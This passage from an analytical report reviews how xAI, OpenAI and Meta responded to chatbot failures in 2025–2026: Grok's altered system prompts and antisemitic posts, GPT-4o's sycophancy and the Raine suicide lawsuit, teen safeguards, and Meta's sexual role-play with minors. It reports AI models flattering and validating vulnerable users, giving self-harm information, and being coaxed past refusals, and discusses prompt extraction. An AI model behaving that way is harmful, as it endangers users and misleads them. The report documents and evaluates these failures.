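- It would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, so that it could respond faster when automated systems missed something.

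xAI did not say who had made the change, what the new line said or how the person had avoided review. The only available wording came from Grok, whose answers included an instruction to accept the narrative of white genocide as real "even if the query is unrelated". That fits how Grok behaved, but chatbots often invent such details. The AI Futures Project also noted a suggestion that the command might have come through some other tool connected to Grok, in which case publishing the prompt would not have exposed it.

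Many people suspected Musk, who was born in South Africa and had repeatedly promoted the same claims. There is no public evidence that he ordered the change. The result was clumsy, which makes a considered plan slightly less likely, but an impulsive order from a senior person would explain it about as well as a junior employee acting alone. xAI could have made its account more convincing by publishing the deleted line and the record of who approved it.

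xAI put prompts on GitHub within about a day. Criticism clearly prompted this, since xAI announced it in its statement about the incident. *Manipulation of the system prompt*, from the German technology site heise, found that the files consisted mainly of technical instructions, with no sign of political influence. Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* highlighted a line describing Grok as "extremely skeptical".

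### Sixteen hours in July

On 4 July Musk said that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. xAI also added lines to the prompt it published on GitHub. In them, it instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated.

On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages on X for hours. Jewish Insider reported that it named Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with a woman who had a Jewish-sounding surname, and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house and sexually assaulting him. That evening a message on Grok's account said xAI had taken action to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". xAI did not answer when PolitiFact asked what steps it was taking. Musk wrote the next day that Grok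 had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please.

xAI gave a much fuller account late on Friday 11 July, beginning with an apology for Grok's "horrific behavior", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it said, an update to code "upstream" of the Grok account had started adding an old set of instructions to the text that the model read. The underlying model had not changed. xAI switched the account off at 3:13 p.m. the next day, about 16 hours after the update.

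xAI said it had found the lines that caused the fault by ablation, removing parts of a system to see when the fault disappears. One line read "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others were instructions to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering and to reply "just like a human". xAI wrote that together these lines led Grok to put engaging answers ahead of responsible ones and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

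That explanation is plausible and more detailed than the one xAI gave in May, but it doesn't easily cover the cases in which, according to Engadget, Grok brought up the Nazis without any prompting. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts, which anyone could check. He had first suspected the published line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI did not list among the lines responsible.

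| Instruction to Grok | When it applied | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | February 2025 | Users got it from Grok; GitHub publication had not begun |
| Treat "white genocide" as real (wording uncertain) | 14 May | Only Grok's own version |
| Do "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims | From early July, with a short break | On GitHub |
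| You are "not afraid to offend" the politically correct | 7–8 July | Not on GitHub; xAI disclosed it in its explanation |
| Base answers on independent analysis, not on Musk's stated beliefs | From mid-July | On GitHub |

xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on the evening of 8 July and later restored it, according to Techyes. Restoring it makes sense if xAI's tests had cleared that line, but nobody outside the company could repeat those tests on the live account.

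Members of Congress doubted that the prompt was the whole problem. A group of mostly Democratic representatives, led by Tom Suozzi, Don Bacon and Josh Gottheimer, wrote to Musk to ask why a reasonable observer should not conclude that the posts reflected biases in the model's training. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, another group asked what processes, "if any", the company used to limit the risk of hate speech, and requested answers by 11 August.

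Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, answered Suozzi's group in August. She called the incident "a bug, plain and simple" and wrote that the model and its training data were unaffected. Suozzi said he was encouraged by such a thorough response.

Lim was probably right about the immediate cause, but she did not fully answer the objection. In a comment that Willison quoted, the programmer Ian Bicking argued that a small change to the prompt would not make other companies' models produce Nazi content. A few lines telling a chatbot to be blunt and match the user's tone should make its answers rude, but should not lead it to give instructions for an assault. If Bicking was right, xAI's model had weak safeguards before anyone changed the code.

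### What became of the three promises

xAI kept its promise to publish prompts for about six months. It was at its most useful in mid-July 2025, when users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI explained that the model reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion of its own, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. Asked for its surname, Grok had also searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and repeated it.

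xAI changed the prompts and published the edits on GitHub, where Willison (2025) found a new instruction that Grok's answers "must stem from your independent analysis". In this case, outsiders could read both the company's explanation and the exact changes it made.

By November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) had reported that xAI regularly released prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3 and the Grok account on X. It found that three of xAI's four main rivals, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, published none for their leading models.

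In September 2026, the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as xAI has called itself since becoming part of SpaceX, showed updates to several projects that month, but the company had last changed the published Grok prompts on 18 November 2025. It had released new models in the meantime, including Grok 4.6, which SiliconANGLE covered in August in *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Grok may still have been running on the ten-month-old instructions, but it is far more likely that xAI had stopped publishing new ones. The old files were still online and could mislead a visitor who didn't check the date.

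Even while xAI was updating the files, they did not always match what Grok received. The July lines prove this, though there is a fairly innocent explanation. xAI called them "deprecated", or retired, so they may date from before it began publishing prompts in May. Staff copied the prompts to GitHub by hand, so the public saw what xAI intended Grok to receive. Willison called this manual process "clearly not adequate" and suggested updating the files automatically whenever a new prompt went live. That would help, provided the automatic copy included any text the surrounding code added.

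Whether xAI kept its promise to review prompt changes is harder to judge. Someone may well have reviewed the code for the July update without realising that it would bring back old instructions. In that case xAI kept the promise as worded, since no employee had modified the prompt without review, but the review failed to catch the problem. xAI wrote in July that it tested the Grok account end to end before releasing changes, including against the range of personalities found on X. Either it skipped those tests for this update or they missed a serious failure that users found within hours.

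It is also unclear whether the review applies to Musk. xAI promised to stop "employees" from acting alone, but Musk, as the owner, could overrule a reviewer. After the Defense Department announced a $200 million contract with xAI in July, ten House Democrats asked the department whether Musk could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" the version of Grok it would use. They could not have learned this from the published prompts, which include the instructions but not who ordered them.

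In May xAI said its monitoring team would cover all hours. Nobody outside the company can confirm that the team exists, but its work should show in how fast xAI reacts. xAI noticed the bad answers "on the morning of July 8" and disabled the account at 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. It did not report anyone spotting a problem overnight, though there may have been few bad posts at first. Still, the first public test of round-the-clock monitoring went badly, and xAI responded by promising "additional observability systems" without describing them.

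xAI does still publish some prompts, for a different product. In July 2026 security researchers found that Grok Build, its coding assistant, was uploading users' entire code collections to xAI's storage. In one test the task needed 192 kilobytes and the tool sent 5.1 gigabytes, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026). The uploads could include passwords and continued even if the user had turned off the setting that shared data to improve the model. Musk promised to delete the data, and the company published the tool's source code, including its prompts, within days.

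xAI responded to a scandal by publishing internal files, as it had in May 2025, and this time the files were more informative. Willison (2026) found that the uploading code was still present but apparently disabled. Huxiu reported that xAI had turned the uploads off with a switch on its own servers, so in theory it could turn them back on without users installing anything. Outsiders could not verify that the company had deleted the data.

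### What published prompts can and cannot show

Anthropic's longer record better shows what the practice can achieve. In September 2026, two years after it started, Anthropic was still publishing Claude's prompts along with their earlier versions. On the scale used here, that is a confirmed change that has lasted, while xAI's publication of Grok's prompts was one that lapsed.

Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompts for two successive models. He found a long new section forbidding Claude to reproduce lyrics, which Anthropic had added within days of news that music publishers were suing it. An automated summary of the changes listed several rules Anthropic had dropped, including ones against inviting users to continue a conversation. Critics who worry about people becoming dependent on chatbots would want to know about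 those removals, which they would have had to infer from Claude's behaviour if Anthropic had not published its past prompts.

A rule missing from the published prompt may still apply. Instructions about when Claude could end an abusive conversation had disappeared from the published text, but when Willison asked Claude about them, it described them in detail. According to its answer, they belonged to a separate block that was added when certain features were switched on. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Anthropic does leave some sections out of the published prompts, and it doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code and Cowork.

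Published system prompts are best at exposing crude, hastily added instructions. After the May incident, the AI Futures Project argued that a company with a patient plan to manipulate opinion would instead train the model to do it, which would be subtler and leave no trace in the prompt. The group therefore wanted developers to also publish their model specifications, the documents that set out how they want a model to behave. OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less done so.

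A dishonest company could publish one prompt and use another. Users can sometimes get a chatbot to print its instructions and compare them with the published version, but the result is not always reliable. When a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, refused to reveal its prompt, Willison first took this as a sign of secrecy. He later added that the apparent refusal might be a display fault, and that text someone had extracted might have come from a web search that found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt.

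The AI Futures Project argued that the law could deter companies from lying about their system prompts. Companies also have reasons to lie about car emissions or calories, it said, but most don't, because regulators and investors punish an outright lie more harshly than silence. It also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers, since an engineer would know if the real prompt differed from the published one. The European Union has taken a step in this direction with its code of practice, which asks signatories to include the system prompt in their report on each model.

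### Sexualised images in 2026

Around the start of 2026, X users got Grok to edit photographs of real people, including children, to make them appear undressed or in revealing clothes. Grok posted many of the results publicly. Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In mid-January he added that he knew of no naked images of minors produced by Grok.

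xAI's own product made and published the pictures, and the company could have blocked the requests, though it is also reasonable to hold users responsible for what they request. Musk's denial was also narrower than the complaint, since much of the anger was about images of people in bikinis or underwear.

On 9 January, X limited image generation on the site to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this turned the ability to make unlawful images into a premium service. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok at about the same time. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. The European Commission opened an investigation later that month.

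X had replaced a weak restriction with a much stronger one in five days, most likely because of pressure from governments, although victims and journalists had raised concerns first. Six Democratic senators also wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that they were troubled by the Pentagon's use of Grok, given its reported record of "generating deepfake pornography of children", and asked what safeguards applied.

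xAI's public prompts were little help to anyone trying to understand this episode. The company had last updated them in November, and whether Grok would undress a stranger also depended on the image model, its filters and who could use the editing tool.

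## ChatGPT's flattery and users in crisis, 2025–2026

xAI blamed Grok's worst answers on faulty instructions. OpenAI's best-known chatbot failure of 2025 came from training, which outsiders cannot check by reading a prompt. On 24 and 25 April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind most ChatGPT conversations, and the new version was so eager to please that the company withdrew it within days. AI researchers call this fault sycophancy. It can sound harmless, but OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about users' mental health.

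OpenAI first explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the week it withdrew the update, where it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison (2025) found that post thin and was delighted when OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains ChatGPT updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, OpenAI's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, whether users like it, and whether it follows OpenAI's published model specification. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

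An example with invented numbers shows how this could go wrong. Someone asks whether to leave a good job to sell a doubtful invention. A frank answer scores 8 out of 10 on the older signals and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If user approval makes up a tenth of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 7.6 to 5.4. If it makes up four tenths, the flattering answer scores higher, at 6.6 to 6.4, and training starts to favour flattery.

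OpenAI thought the ratings were only part of the cause. It had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI then checked the update in four ways:

- Tests on prepared questions generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy.
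- Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked the model's answers on subjects such as suicide.
- Staff who specialise in model behaviour chatted with the new version. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
- A small number of ChatGPT users tried it and seemed to like it.

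The user trial offered little protection because it measured approval, which the new reward signal had trained the model to win. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company's release tests covered neither. The figures were good but a few testers were uneasy, and managers chose to launch the update, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call."

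By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It edited the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users' complaints probably sped up the response, since OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up, but the company was also monitoring its own data.

OpenAI promised several changes to how it releases updates. The best evidence of what it did next is in its GPT-5 system card of August 2025 and the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* of 27 October 2025.

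| Promise in May 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before a launch | A sycophancy test in the GPT-5 system card |
| Treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the figures look good | No publicly known case |
| Give testers' impressions more weight | Nothing that outsiders can see |
| Add an optional early trial "in some cases" | Too loosely worded to check |
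| Widen the tests done before release | Tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, from October 2025 |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | The addendum, published 24 days after the update it describes |

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that its new default model scored about a third as high for sycophancy as GPT-4o. The company had kept its most specific promise, and outsiders could confirm that the test existed, but they could not tell what OpenAI would have done about a bad result. That matters because OpenAI's own testers had warned it in April, and no rule required anyone to act on the warning. The Preparedness Framework did not include such a rule because sycophancy is not among the dangers it tracks.

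### The Raine family's lawsuit

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, in California that April. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. Another chatbot developer, Character.AI, had faced a similar suit in autumn 2024, and the judge had let most of the claims proceed.

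Adam had first used ChatGPT for homework. In December, according to Fortune's (2025) account of the complaint, he told the chatbot that he was thinking about suicide. It sometimes gave him crisis resources but often did not, and it supplied information that could help him harm himself. The complaint counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. This comparison is limited as evidence, because a reply urging someone to call a crisis line may also mention suicide. It is harder to explain why the conversations continued even though OpenAI's own systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content. If that count is right, the software could often recognise the danger, but the company had not arranged an adequate response.

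OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day of the lawsuit. It did not name the Raines, but it conceded that ChatGPT could fail in much the way they described. OpenAI said that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that over a long one "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, then much later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also admitted that its filters had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

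OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but was speaking sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases". The lawsuit probably sped up the company's changes more than it caused them, since some of the work had already begun. Earlier in August, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and had started reminding users to take breaks during long sessions.

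### New controls for teenagers and people in distress

A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI outlined its plans for the next 120 days. Its clearest promise was parental controls within a month, which it introduced on 29 September. OpenAI said it had begun building family features earlier that year. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025) noted that the controls followed the Raine suit and that OpenAI had developed them with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families.

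A parent and teenager can link their ChatGPT accounts when the parent sends an invitation and the teenager accepts it. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off voice, memory or image generation. Linking also reduces graphic content and romantic or violent role play, and the teenager can't turn these limits off. If OpenAI's software detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained staff reviews the case. They contact the parent if they see signs of acute distress, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025).

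The alert is the most important of these features, because previously a parent could find out what a child was telling ChatGPT only by reading the chats. But the system depends on teenagers' cooperation. A teenager who is hiding something can decline the invitation or unlink the accounts later, though OpenAI would tell the parent if the accounts were unlinked.

OpenAI responded to that problem by estimating users' ages. It set out the plan in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) on 16 September, saying it put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflicted. It began rolling out the system on 20 January 2026. The system estimates whether someone is under 18 from signals such as the age they gave, how long they have had the account and when they are usually active, and applies the teenage restrictions if they probably are. In *Our approach to age prediction* (2026),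 OpenAI said that an adult it had misjudged could regain full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company. This is an imposition on adults, but without an age check, a child could avoid the restrictions by entering a false birth year.

OpenAI also began routing sensitive messages from users of every age to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, even if the user had chosen another model. It had found that these models followed safety guidelines more consistently. Some users of GPT-4o objected strongly. In a statement that Willison quoted on 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI was still testing the system, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if asked. In October OpenAI began sending many of these messages to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model that it had just updated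 for such conversations.

On 14 October OpenAI named the members of its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The council only advises, and OpenAI had said in September that it remained accountable for its own choices. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) repeated a criticism from the technology site Ars Technica that none of the eight members specialised in suicide prevention. This was a strange gap, since OpenAI announced the council seven weeks after the Raine suit. A separate network of physicians who reviewed its models' answers did include psychiatrists.

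### Altman relaxes the rules, and OpenAI publishes figures

On the day OpenAI announced the council, Altman wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. He said OpenAI had now managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. He also said it would allow erotica for verified adults from December.

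Altman had a point about adults who were not at risk, but he gave no evidence that OpenAI had dealt with the danger to the others. OpenAI published some evidence 13 days later in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated how many users showed signs of three kinds of trouble each week and how much better the GPT-5 update of 3 October handled them. The second row below assumes 800 million weekly users, the number Altman had given that month.

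| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Number of people | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Fall in unsatisfactory answers in actual use, compared with GPT-5 in August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall on hard cases judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
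| Score on OpenAI's automated test, before and after the update | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

The first two rows count people whose messages contained possible signs, which are much less certain than a diagnosis. The groups also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI compared detecting these signs to testing for a rare disease. If a disease affects 100 people in a million, and a test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, about 10,000 healthy people will test positive. The true numbers could therefore be much lower, or higher if the software misses people who express distress indirectly. The figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT made worse, since many would have been ill anyway.

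The improvements are harder to interpret because OpenAI reported only the percentage reduction in bad answers in actual use, not the starting rate. A drop from 20% of answers to 7% would be a 65% reduction, and so would a drop from 2% to 0.7%, but the first would leave ten times as many bad answers.

The automated tests probably exaggerate the progress. OpenAI acknowledged that it had built the new tests around cases its existing models were not yet answering ideally. Suppose two models are equally good, and each mishandles one conversation in ten at random. If testers try the second model only on conversations the first mishandled, the second will handle about 90% of them well and look much better. The update may still have been a large improvement, but a jump from 27% to 92% on cases chosen this way is weak evidence of its size.

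The clinicians' judgements are better evidence, and they show smaller gains. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 answers, but they agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. Some experts would therefore object even to answers that scored perfectly on OpenAI's own guidelines. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that disagreement, and for releasing any figures when it must have expected headlines about a million suicidal users.

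The day after the figures appeared, Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI before leaving in 2024, responded in an essay for *The New York Times*. He doubted Altman's claim that the company had dealt with the problem and called on OpenAI to prove it before bringing back erotica. He noted that OpenAI had not said how common these conversations had been in earlier months, and wanted it to publish such figures regularly, as some social media companies do with data about harmful content.

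This request was modest because OpenAI had already built the software to do the counting. A single estimate cannot show whether the number of people in trouble is rising. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described new tests that simulate long conversations but contained no new estimate. The erotica was also late. ARY News' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) carried a January Reuters report that the company was still preparing to allow adult content. Age prediction was therefore meant both to protect teenagers and to let OpenAI loosen the rules for everyone else.

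### What OpenAI argued in court

OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit on 25 November 2025. It argued that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It noted that its terms forbade asking for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of truth. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

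The same day, OpenAI published a much gentler post, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). The company offered the family its "deepest sympathies" and promised to handle such cases with care, transparency and respect. It said that it was legally required to respond to the allegations and that the complaint had quoted Adam's chats selectively.

Some of the contrast is normal. Defendants usually raise every available argument because they may not be able to add one later, and OpenAI was entitled to show the court the rest of the chats. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to what caused his death. But "unforeseeable" is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in August that it had trained its models since early 2023 to respond to people who say they want to hurt themselves. The company clearly expected such people to use ChatGPT, whatever the terms of use said.

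The 100 referrals are weaker evidence than they seem, because OpenAI had conceded that ChatGPT might offer a crisis line early on and give a dangerous answer later. The family's lawyer focused on the dangerous answers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* quoted the lawyer as saying that ChatGPT had steered Adam away from telling his parents, and that OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of his life.

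The full transcripts would do more to settle the dispute than either side's excerpts. OpenAI had given them to the court under seal, citing privacy. In December it added that the family wanted only part of them to stay sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision.

Plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits that November, accusing OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o without adequate safety measures. By late February 2026, a California court had combined some of the mental health cases into one proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court to expect more.

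### GPT-4o's retirement and the 2026 safeguards

OpenAI had tested GPT-4o in a single week in 2024 and made it sycophantic in 2025, but it was also the model some users loved most. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, mainly citing low demand. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Critics had wanted the model removed for safety reasons, but the timing is only weak evidence that they caused its removal, because OpenAI had kept it available for almost six months after the Raine suit.

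In May 2026 OpenAI addressed two weaknesses it had described the previous August. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that adults could name a friend or relative whom OpenAI may notify if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. OpenAI also started giving the model short summaries of safety-related context, so that earlier warning signs would still affect later answers. It reported that in its own tests the summaries improved the rate of safe answers by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% when users might harm others.

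On 18 August, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and study features that it turns on for users it knows or believes to be 13 to 17. Unusually, outsiders tested the product both before and after the change. In July and early August, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, asked ChatGPT questions teenagers were likely to ask. It repeated them on the same kinds of accounts after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all.

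The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, dated 7 October 2026, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play, but it failed to refer teenagers to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it, and some protections had worsened since the launch. Testers wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and the parents' accounts received no alerts. Alerts were sent only for accounts with weeks of such conversations.

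Age prediction also did badly. The testers registered some accounts as adults, used them for many days and told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI's system never switched the accounts to the teenage version.

AsiaOne's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the testers may have done most of their work before the parental controls had finished activating. That could explain the missing alerts, and it fits the finding that older accounts did produce them. The institute thought instead that alerts depended on how much sensitive history an account had built up. Either way, a parent who links an account because of a crisis may get no alert during it. OpenAI's objection does not explain the failure to recognise users who said they were 13, which has nothing to do with parental controls.

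The institute takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews. Common Sense Media had also helped design the original controls, and one of its directors had called them "a good starting point". These ties might be expected to produce a lenient review, so the harsh verdict a year later is more persuasive. On the scale used here, the parental controls are a confirmed change that has lasted, but the best outside test suggests that they don't yet serve their main purpose reliably.

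### Florida and eight other states sue

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named Altman as a defendant. The state accused them of marketing ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and offered instructions to children considering suicide, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* reported that Florida wanted fines and a ban on collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent. Within two weeks, a coalition of state attorneys general had asked the company for information. OpenAI said it was cooperating and took their concerns seriously (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026)).

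Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) noted that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and helped some users plan violence. OpenAI described its April 2025 update in similar terms but called the result a mistake, while the states say it was intentional.

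The eight states rely on consumer protection law, which mainly governs what a company tells its customers, so they may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, the hardest part of the Raines' case. They are asking for fines, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want the courts to restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That request goes well beyond child safety and comes from a further claim that OpenAI's agents had hacked other companies.

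When Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced her suit, she quoted a recent interview in which Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. "We refuse to accept that," she said (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). People accept a similar bargain with cars and medicines, so Altman's view is less outrageous than it sounds. But regulators usually have a say in how much harm those products may do, while in 2025 OpenAI mostly decided that for itself.

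OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lacked, and that no system could be perfect. It said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". It had some reason to object to being singled out, since Meta's chatbot rules for children had also caused an outcry in August 2025. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reported that all the states' allegations might date from before ChatGPT for Teens, though the states doubted that the current version was any safer. But the protections OpenAI listed were mostly for teenagers, and did not answer the claims about adults or the charge that OpenAI had misled customers about the earlier versions.

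## Meta's chatbot rules for children, 2025–2026

On 26 April 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) reported evidence from several months of tests that Meta's chatbots would hold sexual conversations with children. The article appeared three weeks after Meta released Llama 4 with only a brief model card, and four months before the Raine family sued OpenAI. The newspaper tested both Meta AI, the assistant built into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. Meta makes some of these characters and its users make others.

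Reporters held hundreds of conversations while posing as people of different ages. In January, Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the tester began by stating an age and school grade. It often refused at first or changed the subject, but testers could regularly overcome this by asking it to return to the earlier scene.

Meta's staff had found much the same. One employee wrote in an internal note that the chatbot would break its rules "within a few prompts", even for a user who said they were 13. According to the newspaper's sources, Meta had loosened the rules on purpose. At the DEF CON hacking convention in 2023, its chatbot had been harder to provoke than its rivals' but also duller. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly complained that the team was being too cautious, and Meta then exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. A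 Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

### "Manufactured" tests and real restrictions

A Meta spokesman called the use described by the reporters "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Meta also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of its AI's responses to users under 18 over 30 days, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*.

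Meta had a point about frequency, because people who try to provoke a chatbot will find failures that most users never see. But Meta's own measurements showed that the problem also occurred in real use, where 0.02% of responses to teenagers, or one in 5,000, were sexual. If teenagers received 100 million responses in a month (an invented figure), 20,000 would be sexual.

Ticong wrote in *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (2026) that Meta's contractors had reportedly used fake teenage accounts to try risky prompts on rivals' chatbots. If so, Meta found this method useful for testing other companies' products. Companies red-team their own models in much the same way.

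After the newspaper shared its findings, Meta disputed their importance but created a separate version of Meta AI, which would not go beyond kissing, for accounts registered to teenagers. It also sharply limited explicit conversations in the voices of celebrities such as John Cena, whom it had reportedly assured that their voices would not be used this way. Press criticism clearly caused these changes, since Meta made them in response to the findings.

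The restrictions stopped the chatbot at kissing, so it could still conduct a romance with a 13-year-old. They also depended on the age users gave at registration, and in tests shortly before publication, Meta AI often continued sexual scenarios with users who said they were underage. A sexualised schoolgirl character that the newspaper had reported to Meta in February was still available to adults in April.

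Politicians responded after Meta had made these changes. On 29 April, senators told Zuckerberg in a letter that the company had put profit before children's safety (Senator Blackburn's office, 2025). State attorneys general wrote to Meta on 27 May (South Carolina Attorney General's office, 2025). According to the Virginia Attorney General's office (2025), they asked whether Meta had intentionally removed safeguards to allow sexual role-play, whether the role-play was still available and whether Meta would stop it. They wanted answers by 10 June.

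### The leaked standards

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Global News carried the story as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. Staff and contractors who built and trained Meta's chatbots used the document, which was more than 200 pages long, to decide which answers were acceptable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it.

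The standards allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to comment on a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also let chatbots write arguments demeaning people because of their race, or false stories about real people if a disclaimer said the stories were untrue. According to the document, acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

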